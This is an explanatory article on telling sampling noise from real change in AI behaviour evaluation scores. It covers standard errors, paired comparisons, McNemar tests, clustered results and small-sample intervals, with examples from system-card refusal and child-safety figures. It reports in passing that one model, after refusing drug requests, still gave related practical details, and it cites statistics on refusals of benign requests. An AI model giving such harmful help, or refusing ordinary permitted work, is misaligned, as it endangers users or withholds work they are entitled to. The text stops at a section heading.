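# Small differences in AI behaviour evaluations: telling sampling variation from real change, and how to report it

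## What a small behavioural delta is and why scores move

Besides testing what a large language model can do, developers test how it behaves, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or how it answers a user who mentions self-harm. Each test produces a score, usually a percentage. When developers release a new model, they publish its scores next to those of earlier models in a system card, the report that accompanies the release. A behavioural delta is the difference between two models (or two versions or settings of one model) in how often or how strongly a behaviour appears on the same evaluation. Many of these deltas are only a few points wide, and scores vary by that much even when behaviour stays the same.

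Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that in long test conversations about child safety, Claude Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 84% (± 6%) of the time, compared with 89% (± 5%) for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. Both models were tested through the API, the interface software developers use to reach a model, with no system prompt (the standing instructions a product normally places before a conversation). A reader has to decide whether these scores show that the newer model was less safe around children, that nothing changed, or only that the test was too coarse to tell. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November, but the same question arises with every release.

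### How a behaviour score comes about

In the simplest design, an evaluator sends the model a set of prompts. A grader (a person or, usually, another language model) decides whether each response shows the behaviour, and the score is the share of responses that do. Anthropic's single-turn test of harmful requests works this way, with prompts covering 16 policy areas in seven languages.

The child-safety figures come from a more elaborate procedure. Policy experts at Anthropic specify a fictional user's identity, goals and tactics. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6 in this card, plays that user over several turns while the model under test replies. A grader checks the whole conversation against a rubric written for that risk area, and the conversation passes only if the model behaved appropriately throughout. The card's new test of influence operations has sixteen scenarios with ten conversations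 each, so its score is a percentage of 160 verdicts, and a different verdict on one conversation changes the score by about 0.6 percentage points. Rubrics also differ in strictness, so Anthropic warns against comparing scores across risk areas. Under the influence-operations rubric, for example, a model fails if it gives even partial help toward a harmful end.

Ability tests resemble behaviour tests but measure skill instead of tendencies. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour, such as biases or an appetite for risk, "propensities", and distinguishes the failures they cause from failures caused by lack of skill. A mathematics test measures whether the model can find the answer, and its designers choose questions of graded difficulty so that models spread out along the scale. A refusal test measures what the model does when it could easily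 either comply or refuse. Its prompts mostly call for the same response, and developers train models hard to give that response, so scores pile up at one end of the scale. Fable 5.1 refused 0% of benign requests on the API and gave harmless responses to 99.90% of single-turn harmful requests about child safety. Scores this close to the end have little room to move in one direction, and a handful of responses determines the whole delta. Multi-turn tests, where the simulated user keeps pushing, leave more room, and the same model scored 60% on those about suicide and self-harm.

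### Six reasons for a score to move

A score depends partly on which prompts were selected from all those the evaluator might have used. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" and tries to estimate the average score over that whole population. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models answering the same 100 true-or-false questions. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, and each model gives the same answers every time. The number right would still typically vary by about 5 from one set of 100 questions to another, so a lead of two is not unusual.

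**Randomness in responses.** A language model normally picks each word at random, favouring the more probable ones, so the same prompt can produce a refusal in one run and compliance in the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists the hardware and the test environment as sources of randomness. In a multi-turn test, the simulated user's messages vary too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that for one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the majority verdict of twenty runs on 92.5% of prompts.

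How much each of these two sources contributes depends on the test. Miller considers a case where prompts range evenly from ones the model always fails to ones it always passes. Variance, the usual measure of spread, is then 1/12 from the choice of prompts plus 1/6 from randomness in the answers. Averaging two answers per prompt cuts the total by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. Repeats can't remove more than two thirds of the variance, because the part due to the choice of prompts remains. They help even less when a model refuses nearly every prompt every time.

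Miller advises against removing this randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it always give its most likely answer. In the same example, a prompt that the model passes 60% of the time becomes one it always passes, and a 40% prompt becomes one it always fails. The variance between prompts triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the old total variance (1/12 + 1/6), so a single run is no more precise than before. In a second example, the average shifts from 2/3 to 3/4, although the model is the same.

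Graders make both random and systematic errors. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested the effect of random errors by flipping verdicts at random in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on observed disagreement. The ranking of models barely changed, but the simulations could not rule out systematic error. Random errors can still shift a score that is near 0% or 100%. For example, if 990 of 1,000 responses are good and a grader gets 2% wrong at random, it fails about 20 good responses (990 × 0.02) and passes almost none of the bad ones (10 × 0.02 = 0.2), so a true score of 99% comes out as about 97%.

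A grader's systematic bias can be much larger than its random variation. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across twelve versions of the instruction to one grading model. Running the grader again with the same instruction would not expose this bias. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that such repetition measures only the grader's randomness. If a bias affects both models alike, much of it cancels out of the delta, but a bias against the new model's writing style remains.

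A score can move because evaluators changed the test by replacing prompts, swapping graders or fixing software. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) rewrote its bank of prompts about violence and moved the grader for one coding test from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. Claude Fable 5, a model already on sale, scored 98.51% (± 0.14%) on harmful requests in the claude.ai app in the June card and 99.54% (± 0.07%) in the September one, a difference several times the stated margins. Anthropic attributes shifts in older models' scores to "routine evaluation updates", but the set-up also differed, because Fable 5's safety classifiers were active in June, while the September tests ran without the extra production safeguards. A reader who compared the old model's score from the old card with the new model's score from the new card would mistake the effects of these changes for a difference in behaviour.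 Evaluators can avoid this by rerunning the old model on the new test, as Anthropic did for four models after it changed the tasks and the grader in an automated attack test.

**A different training run.** Training also involves chance, so two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models. Wang counts random seeds and the number of training steps among the sources of noise. Whether this variation should be treated as noise depends on the question. For a customer choosing between two finished models, a difference that arose by chance in training is still real. A researcher needs several runs before crediting the difference to a new training method.

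The evaluator is looking for a **real change in behaviour**, meaning a difference that would show up again with new prompts and new responses, under a grader that isn't biased towards either model.

### Standard error, confidence interval, p-value, power

Sampling variation is the change in a score that comes from which prompts were drawn and which responses were generated. The standard error is its typical size. The example below uses invented numbers.

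A model answers 200 unrelated prompts once each and behaves appropriately on 180, so its score is 90%. For pass-or-fail scores, the standard error is the square root of (share passed × share failed ÷ number of prompts), which here is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.2 points, either side of the score, so it runs from about 86% to 94%. The 95% means that if the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times with new prompts, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true rate.

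Some published error bars show one standard error instead of a 95% interval, which makes them roughly half as wide. Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses beneath each score, whereas *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* recommends the 95% interval as the default. A reader who sees "±" without a definition has to find out which one it means.

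Now suppose that a very large earlier test put the previous model's rate at 93%, precisely enough to treat as exact. (Real comparisons are harder because both rates are uncertain.) To judge whether behaviour has got worse, we can calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the new model's true rate were also 93%. With 200 prompts, the standard error at 93% is √(0.93 × 0.07 ÷ 200) = 1.8 points, so the 3-point gap is 3 ÷ 1.8 = 1.7 standard errors. A gap at least that large turns up about one time in ten, so the p-value is about 0.1. People very often misread the p-value as the probability that nothing has changed.

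By convention, analysts call a result statistically significant when the p-value falls below 0.05. A false positive is a significant result when the models do not differ, and the convention accepts one in every twenty such comparisons. A false negative is a real difference that the test fails to flag. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. In the example, if the true rate had dropped from 93% to 90%, a test with 200 prompts would reach significance only about 40% of the time. With 800 prompts, the standard error halves and the power rises to about 88%. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) notes more generally that evaluations with few questions will probably miss small differences.

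So the standard error is useful but limited in scope. The table applies to the usual standard error, which analysts compute from how much scores vary across prompts.

| Source of movement | Does the usual standard error include it? |
|---|---|
| Prompts drawn | Yes, if each prompt is an independent draw |
| Randomness in responses | Yes |
| Grader error | The scatter from random slips, yes; a consistent lean, no |
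| Changed test set or test software | No |
| Different training run | No |
| Real change in behaviour | No; this is the signal to set against the error |

The condition in the first row is often not met. Ten conversations from one scenario form a cluster, a group of results that are not independent, and they provide less information than ten conversations from ten scenarios. As a shortcut, some evaluators run the same prompts several times and report the spread of the averages. Wang points out that this measures randomness in the responses but not the variation that comes from which prompts were sampled. That is fine for someone who cares only about those exact prompts, but this is rare.

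More data does not fix the errors in the "no" rows. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that ordinary 95% intervals contain the true value less often as the number of items grows. Extra items shrink the standard error but not the error due to the choice of grader and the wording of its instruction, so the interval narrows around the wrong number.

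### Detectable and important are different things

Anthropic reports that, through the API, Claude Fable 5 refuses 0.01% (± 0.01%) of benign requests and Claude Opus 5 refuses 0.09% (± 0.02%). This gap is easy to detect, but it amounts to 8 extra refusals in 10,000 requests, which few users would notice. The child-safety gap of five more failed conversations in every hundred would matter a great deal if it were real, but it is about as wide as the margins around it.

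The size of a difference doesn't establish its importance either. Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of single-turn harmful requests, against 96.34% for Opus 5, and most of that gap came from questions about illegal drugs. Typically, Fable 5.1 refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details, framed as harm reduction. Many of these responses discouraged drug use but still failed, because Anthropic deliberately grades this test conservatively. Judging whether the gap is a serious regression requires reading the responses, because a p-value doesn't measure severity.

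### Two ways to be wrong

One mistake is to report noise as a real change. If the noise looks like a decline, the developer's staff look for a fault that isn't there and perhaps retrain the model into refusing more than it should. If it looks like an improvement, other companies relax their own precautions because of a gain that will disappear at the next test.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real regression as noise, which mostly harms users, and they may be users the developer has less information about. In the child-safety tests, Fable 5.1 scored 100% on claude.ai, where it ran with Anthropic's system prompt, so a real decline in the underlying model would mainly affect people using other companies' products without comparable instructions.

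When the size of a test is fixed, reducing the risk of missing a real change increases the risk of a false alarm. In the 200-prompt example, an evaluator who raised the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 would detect the three-point drop about 63% of the time instead of 40%, but would also get a false alarm for one in five unchanged models. The extra false alarms would not be worth accepting when testing a chatbot's tone, but they may be when testing child safety, provided the evaluator follows up with a larger test before publicising the result.

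## The standard error of a difference between two models

The margin of error beside a model's score applies only to that score. The difference between two scores has its own standard error, which has to be calculated separately. Most current advice on how to do this goes back to Miller's 2024 paper, written at Anthropic, which adapted formulas long used for experiments in other sciences. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes using the same formulas to compare models in inspect_evals, a collection of more than 70 tests created with the UK AI Security Institute.

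One invented example runs through what follows. An evaluator sends the same 500 prompts, once each, to an old model and a new one. The old model behaves appropriately on 455 of them (91%) and the new one on 445 (89%), so the delta is −2 points. The results match up like this:

| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 435 | 20 | 455 |
| Old model fails | 10 | 35 | 45 |
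| Total | 445 | 55 | 500 |

Twenty prompts turned worse, ten turned better, and 470 came out the same.

### Treating the two scores separately

Miller treats the prompts as a random draw from a larger population, so the standard error describes how much the difference between the two models might change with other prompts of the same kind. Staff usually write the prompts for a behaviour test instead of sampling them from real traffic. In that case, prompts "of the same kind" are ones the same people might have written, and the interval does not account for users who ask differently.

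Miller's general formula for the standard error of an average score is √(Var(s) ÷ n), where Var(s) is the variance of the results and n is the number of prompts. For pass-or-fail results this reduces to the formula already used, but that simpler formula is wrong for graded scores. Miller notes that Meta applied it to fractional scores in its report on the Llama 3 models, which tends to make the margins too wide.

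In the example, the old model's standard error is √(0.91 × 0.09 ÷ 500) = 1.28 points and the new model's is √(0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 500) = 1.40 points. If the two scores were independent, the squares of their standard errors would add:

SE(unpaired) = √(1.28² + 1.40²) = 1.90 points

The 95% half-width is 1.96 × 1.90 = 3.7 points, so the interval for the difference runs from −5.7 to +1.7 points. It is wider than the interval for either score because both scores have sampling error, and the two errors can be in opposite directions.

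The unpaired formula works even when the two models answered different prompts, and it requires only the published scores and margins. For the child-safety scores of 84% (± 6%) and 89% (± 5%), assuming both margins are 95% intervals, the margin on the difference is √(6² + 5²) = 7.8 points, so the difference is −5 ± 7.8 points.

### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

When both models answer the same prompts, the unpaired formula includes uncertainty that doesn't affect the difference between their scores. An unusually hard set of prompts lowers both scores but leaves the difference roughly unchanged. Wang compares this to exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both took the same exam, easier questions can't explain the gap, so the ten points are stronger evidence of a difference in ability.

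A paired comparison starts by subtracting the old model's result from the new model's on each prompt. The difference is −1 for the 20 prompts that turned worse, +1 for the 10 that turned better and 0 for the other 470. These average −10 ÷ 500, or −2 points, so pairing leaves the delta unchanged. The variance of the differences is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, (30 ÷ 500) − 0.02² = 0.0596. Then:

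SE(paired) = √(0.0596 ÷ 500) = 1.09 points

The half-width is now 2.1 points instead of 3.7, and the interval runs from −4.1 to +0.1.

The saving comes from the covariance, a measure of how far the two models tend to pass and fail the same prompts. For models A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

In the example, the two models pass the same 435 of 500 prompts (87%). If their results were unrelated, they would both pass about 0.91 × 0.89 = 81%. The covariance is the difference between these proportions, 0.8700 − 0.8099 = 0.0601. The formula then gives a variance of 0.0819 + 0.0979 − 2 × 0.0601 = 0.0596, as before. Without the covariance term, the variance would be 0.1798, about three times as large, so an unpaired test would need about three times as many prompts for the same precision.

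Pairing needs no new data if the evaluator has kept the result for each prompt, and Miller recommends it whenever it is practical. Outsiders usually see only the two averages, so Miller asks developers to publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' results (0.67 in the example). Readers can also calculate the paired standard error from the correlation and each model's standard error: √(1.28² + 1.40² − 2 × 1.28 × 1.40 × 0.67) = 1.09 points.

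If a developer publishes none of this, Wang's rule of thumb is that the margin on the difference is about the same as the margin on one model's score. For a 90% score on 500 prompts, that is 2.6 points. The rule rests on more than 100,000 pairs of models, in which the variance of a paired difference was usually close to the variance of a single model's results. The example's margin of 2.1 points is lower because its two models agree more often than the rule implies. Wang's evidence comes largely from tests of ability, such as coding and mathematics, so the rule is less certain for refusals or honesty.

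### McNemar's test

For pass-or-fail results, a version of the test Quinn McNemar published in 1947 avoids the normal approximation behind these intervals. It uses only the 30 prompts whose results changed, because the 470 on which the models agree don't show which model does better. If the models were equally good, each of those 30 results would be as likely to improve as to get worse. The p-value is therefore the chance that 30 tosses of a fair coin split 20 to 10 or more unevenly.

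Thirty tosses can come out in 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 ways, and 53,009,102 of those have ten heads or fewer. Dividing gives 0.049. An equally uneven split in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so we double it and get p = 0.099, or about 0.10. (What an evaluator may then say about the new model is a separate matter.)

This is the exact version of the test, and statisticians disagree about whether to use it. The alternatives give somewhat smaller p-values for the same data:

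| Version | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 × 0.0494 | 0.099 |
| Mid-p | 0.099 − 0.028, the chance of exactly 20 to 10 | 0.071 |
| Asymptotic (normal approximation) | (20 − 10) ÷ √30 = 1.83 standard errors | 0.068 |

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. With the threshold at 5%, the exact version's false-positive rate averaged 2% and never went above 3.7%. Because it is this conservative, it misses more real differences. The mid-p version's rate never exceeded 5%, while the asymptotic version's did in 29% of scenarios, reaching 5.4% at most. They advise against reporting the exact version in any situation.

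*Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, nevertheless uses the exact test, because it stays valid at any sample size and often very few items changed outcome (the median was 18). The choice matters less with several hundred prompts. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) simulated tests with 500 prompts and found false-positive rates within about one point of 5% for every version, though the exact test had about three points less power. The choice can still decide a borderline case. Two open models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, differ by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, a 10,042-question test, and Kotawala gets p = 0.049 from the asymptotic version and 0.054 from the exact one. Running both and reporting the smaller p-value is slightly dishonest, so evaluators should choose a version beforehand, and mid-p is a reasonable default.

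### When results come in clusters

So far every prompt has counted as an independent draw. That assumption fails in Anthropic's test of malicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent, because each model gets every prompt ten times. The test has 61 prompts that the model should refuse, such as requests for malware. In the September 2026 system card, Claude Mythos 5.1 refused in 90.3% of its 610 runs, Claude Mythos 5 in 90.7% and Claude Opus 5 in 83.6%. Anthropic gives no margins of error for these rates, but the figures are enough to calculate the smallest and largest plausible margins.

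If all 610 runs are independent, the standard error for Mythos 5.1 is √(0.903 × 0.097 ÷ 610) = 1.2 points, and the 95% margin is ± 2.3 points. If the ten runs of each prompt always agree, nine of them add no information, so the test has only 61 independent results. The standard error is then √(0.903 × 0.097 ÷ 61) = 3.8 points and the margin is ± 7.4 points, both larger by a factor of √10.

The real margin lies somewhere between, and Miller's clustered standard error uses the data to find out where:

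SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1 ÷ n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here n is the total number of results and s̄ is their average. The sum covers every pair of different results from the same cluster, counted in both orders, and each term is the product of the two results' deviations from the average. When results in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. When the results are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error stays close to the ordinary one. The same formula works for a paired delta, with differences in place of scores.

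Miller applied it to Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes each mathematics problem in ten languages.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

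On DROP, then, ignoring the clusters would produce an error bar less than a third of the proper width. MGSM has ten results per cluster, as the Claude Code test does. If ten runs of a malicious prompt agreed only as much as ten translations of a mathematics problem, the margin on the refusal rate would be 1.88 × 2.35 = 4.4 points. Repeated runs of the same prompt probably agree more than translations do, so 4.4 is probably too low.

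Kotawala uses a standard formula, the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of results per cluster. ICC (intra-cluster correlation) is usually between 0, for unrelated results, and 1, for results that always agree. With ten runs per prompt and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 610 runs then give as much information as 610 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 111 independent runs, and the margin is ± 5.5 points.

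None of this matters for Mythos 5.1 against Mythos 5, where the gap of 0.4 points is two runs out of 610 (551 refusals against 553). It matters a good deal for Opus 5, which refused 6.7 points less often than Mythos 5.1. The unpaired formula gives that gap a margin of ± 3.8 points if the runs are independent and ± 11.9 if runs of the same prompt always agree. The gap is therefore either clear or well within the noise, depending on how far runs of the same prompt agree, and only Anthropic has the per-prompt results that would show this. Pairing would probably narrow the margin, since both models were given the same 61 prompts.

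To fix this, the evaluator averages each model's ten runs of each prompt, subtracts one model's average from the other's, and puts the 61 differences into the paired formula. Another option is a mixed model, which gives each prompt its own baseline difficulty and estimates the difference between the two AI models after accounting for it. The tidyverse documentation for vitals, an R package for evaluations, includes a worked example.

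Large clusters can inflate the standard error of a difference even when the questions within them are only weakly correlated. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions, as clusters of about 859. For two models 6.6 points apart, the ICC was only 0.036, but the design effect was 31.5, because the gap was concentrated in certain subjects. The number of questions needed to detect the gap reliably rose from 432 to 13,621. This correction is appropriate for estimating how the models would compare on subjects outside the test, but it isn't needed for comparing them on those 14 subjects alone. Kotawala presents it as a sensitivity check.

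### The smallest difference a test can find

Before running a test, an evaluator can work out whether it is big enough by calculating the minimum detectable difference. By convention, this is the smallest true difference that the test would detect 80% of the time.

A delta is significant at the 5% level when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed deltas scatter around the true delta, so for 80% of them to exceed that threshold, the true delta must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The minimum detectable difference is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors of the delta.

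For the 500-prompt example, that is 2.80 × 1.09 = 3.1 points with pairing and 2.80 × 1.90 = 5.3 points without. A true fall of two points is smaller than both, and even with pairing the test would detect it only about 45% of the time.

To find how many prompts would be enough, write the standard error as √(V ÷ n), where V is the variance of the delta for a single prompt. Setting the target difference δ equal to 2.80 × √(V ÷ n) and solving for n gives:

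n = 7.85 × V ÷ δ²

Detecting a fall from 90% to 88% in an unpaired comparison requires about 3,800 prompts per model, since V = 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1956 and n = 7.85 × 0.1956 ÷ 0.02² = 3,839. In a paired comparison, V depends on the share of prompts whose outcome changes between the models. If that share is 6%, as in the example, then V = 0.06 − 0.02² = 0.0596 and n = 7.85 × 0.0596 ÷ 0.02² = 1,170, so both models must answer the same 1,200 or so prompts. If the share is 12%, they must answer about 2,300. Evaluators can estimate this share from an earlier pair of releases.

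Because δ is squared, small targets get expensive quickly. Finding a one-point fall with 6% of prompts changing takes about 4,700 paired prompts. For clustered results, the evaluator multiplies n by the design effect. An unpaired comparison on a test like the Claude Code one, with both models refusing about 90% of the time, could reliably find a difference of about 5 points if all runs were independent but only about 15 points if runs of one prompt always agreed. (For behaviours that almost never happen, the normal approximation behind all these formulas fails.)

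Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a three-point difference takes 969. The example assumes two models whose scores each have a variance of 1/12 and are correlated at 0.5, but it miscalculates the variance of the difference as 1/9. Miller's own formula gives 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, which reduces the number of questions needed to about 730. The advice is still sensible for behaviour tests, where the differences of interest are often smaller than three points.

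Kotawala ran the same kind of calculation on 40 comparisons among five open models on a public leaderboard. All seven gaps of two points or less were too small for the tests to detect reliably, and all 23 gaps above five points were large enough. Pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula assumes pairing. Kotawala also points out that a difference can be statistically significant even when the test has too few questions to detect a difference of that size reliably. A result that only just reaches p = 0.05 is 1.96 standard errors from zero, and since (1.96 ÷ 2.80)² = 0.49, the test has about half the questions it would need to find a difference of that size 80% of the time.

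Evaluators who can't write more prompts can run the same ones more often. In Miller's full formula, V has three parts:

V = ω² + σ²(A) ÷ K(A) + σ²(B) ÷ K(B)

The first term, ω², measures how much the true difference between the models varies from prompt to prompt. The two σ² terms measure the randomness in each model's responses, and K is the number of runs per prompt. As with a single score, repeated runs reduce only the effect of randomness in responses. They help more with a delta because pairing has already removed much of the variation between prompts, leaving mostly randomness in responses. Wang found this on most of the tests examined. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison, and by 8 in a paired one. If the evaluator also averages many runs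 per question, 2 to 4 points is enough.

To choose the number of runs, Abbas and colleagues run 100 random prompts ten times each and estimate the variance between prompts and the variance between responses to the same prompt. They add runs until the response variance, divided by the number of runs, is well below the variance between prompts. When the answer is a single word, Miller's method of recording the probability the model assigns to that word takes less compute. It removes the randomness in responses, but it can't be used for conversations or for answers the model reaches by reasoning.

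### Overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equal

If two 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level, but if they do overlap, it may still be significant. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, gives this rule. Readers often conclude from overlapping error bars that there is no difference, which *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists among common false readings of confidence intervals.

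Checking whether two error bars overlap compares the gap between the scores with the sum of the half-widths, but independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is smaller. Suppose two models score near 90%, each on its own set of 500 prompts. Each score has a standard error of 1.34 points and a 95% half-width of 2.63 points, so the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 2 × 2.63 = 5.3 points. The difference becomes significant at 1.96 × √2 × 1.34 = 3.7 points. Any gap between 3.7 and 5.3 points is therefore significant even though the error bars overlap.

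Pairing widens the range of differences that are significant even though the two models' intervals overlap. Suppose that in the running example 25 prompts had turned worse instead of 20, with 10 still turning better. The old model scores 91% (interval 88.5% to 93.5%) and the new one scores 88% (interval 85.2% to 90.8%). The intervals overlap by more than two points, and the unpaired margin on the difference of −3 points is ± 3.8. But the paired margin is ± 2.3, and even the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.017.

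*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which tests how well language models tell apart the meanings of a word, uses a paired test for this reason. It also reports that systems with non-overlapping intervals often don't differ significantly once the results are paired. That can't happen with intervals built from standard errors, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two separate standard errors, whatever the correlation. If the intervals don't overlap, the difference is always significant.

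Some authors draw narrower bars so that whether they overlap matches the result of the significance test. In simulations of biodiversity data, *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that 84% intervals worked best for a 5% threshold. The algebra gives a similar answer. If two equal bars just touch at the point of significance, each extends 1.96 ÷ √2 = 1.39 standard errors, which is an 83% interval. This method fails for models tested on the same prompts, because the right width then depends on the correlation between their scores. An interval for the difference itself avoids the problem. If that interval includes zero, the models may still differ. The interval in the original example, −4.1 to +0.1, is compatible with both no change and a fall of four points.

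### Bootstrap and permutation tests

Many evaluators use bootstrapping instead of these formulas. In the running example, a program draws 500 prompts at random from the original 500, with some prompts appearing more than once and others not at all. It keeps both models' results for each prompt together and calculates the delta. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the deltas form the interval, which is close to the ± 2.1 from the paired formula. For clustered results, the program has to draw whole clusters, so when it draws a prompt from the Claude Code test, it includes all ten of that prompt's runs.

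A paired permutation test assumes that the two models are interchangeable. It repeatedly swaps their results on randomly chosen prompts, which flips the sign of the difference on those prompts, and counts how often the overall difference is at least as large as the one observed. For pass-or-fail results with one run per prompt, this is equivalent to the exact McNemar test, so it also gives a p-value of about 0.10.

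Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated, and for a simple pass rate the formulas are enough. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python package that takes a table of per-item results and returns the difference, its interval and a p-value. The package's McNemar test is exact below 25 changed outcomes. Above that it applies a "continuity correction", which Fagerland and colleagues also advise against because it is as conservative as the exact test. The package's test would give p = 0.10 on the running example. Chandrahas also compared nine models' published scores on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correction for the 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant. Only the overall scores were public, so the comparison had to be unpaired. A paired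 comparison might have separated more of the models.

Resampling cannot make up for a shortage of independent results. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, trained small image and text classifiers three times with a modification and three times without, pairing the runs by random seed. In one case the modified version gained 1.03 points, with a bootstrap interval from 0.76 to 1.20, yet the permutation test gave p = 0.24. Both results follow from having only three differences. When all three are positive, resampling cannot produce a negative average, so the bootstrap interval is bound to exclude zero. The permutation test can flip three signs in only 2³ = 8 ways, so its two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, apart from slight simulation error. Du expects the method to detect moderate effects with five or more pairs, but five pairs give a minimum p-value of 2 ÷ 32 = 0.06, and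 it takes six to get below 0.05. *Lost in the Request* warns that the bootstrap is lenient in the same way when only a handful of prompts change outcome, however many prompts the test contains.

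## Small samples and behaviours that almost never happen

One of Anthropic's tests sends a model 300 harmful prompts and 300 benign ones about elections, modelled on patterns in real use. Anthropic's September 2026 card reports a harmless rate of 99.67% (± 0.66%) for Claude Mythos 5.1 on the harmful prompts, which means one failure in 300. The upper end of that interval is 100.33%, which is impossible. The older Claude Mythos 5 passed all 300, and Anthropic reports its 100% without an interval.

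Both oddities come from the usual formula, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With one failure, the standard error is √(0.9967 × 0.0033 ÷ 300) = 0.33 points, and the half-width of the interval is 0.65 points. Using the slightly larger multiplier of the t distribution gives Anthropic's 0.66. With no failures, the standard error is √(1 × 0 ÷ 300) = 0, which would mean that 300 prompts left no uncertainty about the true rate.

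### Why the usual interval fails

The formula depends on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. Near 0% or 100% the curve is lopsided, because a model can fail more often than expected but never fewer than zero times. The formula also estimates the spread from the score itself, so a model that by chance fails less often than its true rate gets an interval that is too high and too narrow.

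Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulations to measure how often different kinds of confidence interval contain the true pass rate, which is called their coverage. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0% and 100%, then simulated 200 tests of each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 prompts). They ran the whole experiment five times. With 100 prompts, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

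We can calculate coverage for the smaller sample sizes from the set-up. With three prompts, there are four possible scores, all equally likely because every true rate is equally likely. Scores of 0 and 3 give intervals of zero width, which never contain the true rate. Scores of 1 and 2 give very wide intervals, which contain it 99% of the time. Coverage is the average, (0 + 0.99 + 0.99 + 0) ÷ 4 = 50%. Averaging over the possible scores in the same way gives the figures for 10 and 30 prompts.

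| Prompts | How often the usual 95% interval contains the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 30 | 87% |
| 100 | 92.5% |

Bootstrap intervals also did badly. With a perfect score, resampling 300 passes can only produce 300 passes, so the interval has zero width. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) advises against the bootstrap below 100 items. In its simulations of paired pass-or-fail results, no bootstrap method reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

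Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval. In their simulations, both contained the true pass rate close to 95% of the time at every test size. When questions came in clusters, intervals from Miller's clustered standard error were also too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own pass rate had the right coverage. For the difference between two models, the usual interval contained the true difference much less than 95% of the time on small tests, whether or not the comparison was paired. The Bayesian intervals again did much better.

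These simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method. Its single-model interval assumes that all true rates are equally likely, and the data were generated that way, so its average coverage has to be 95%. Bowyer and colleagues also tested rates that did not fit this assumption. The intervals were then sometimes too wide, though this problem shrank as they added prompts. But the highest rate they tested on its own was 95%, and many behaviour scores are above 99%.

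### Thousands of prompts can still be too few

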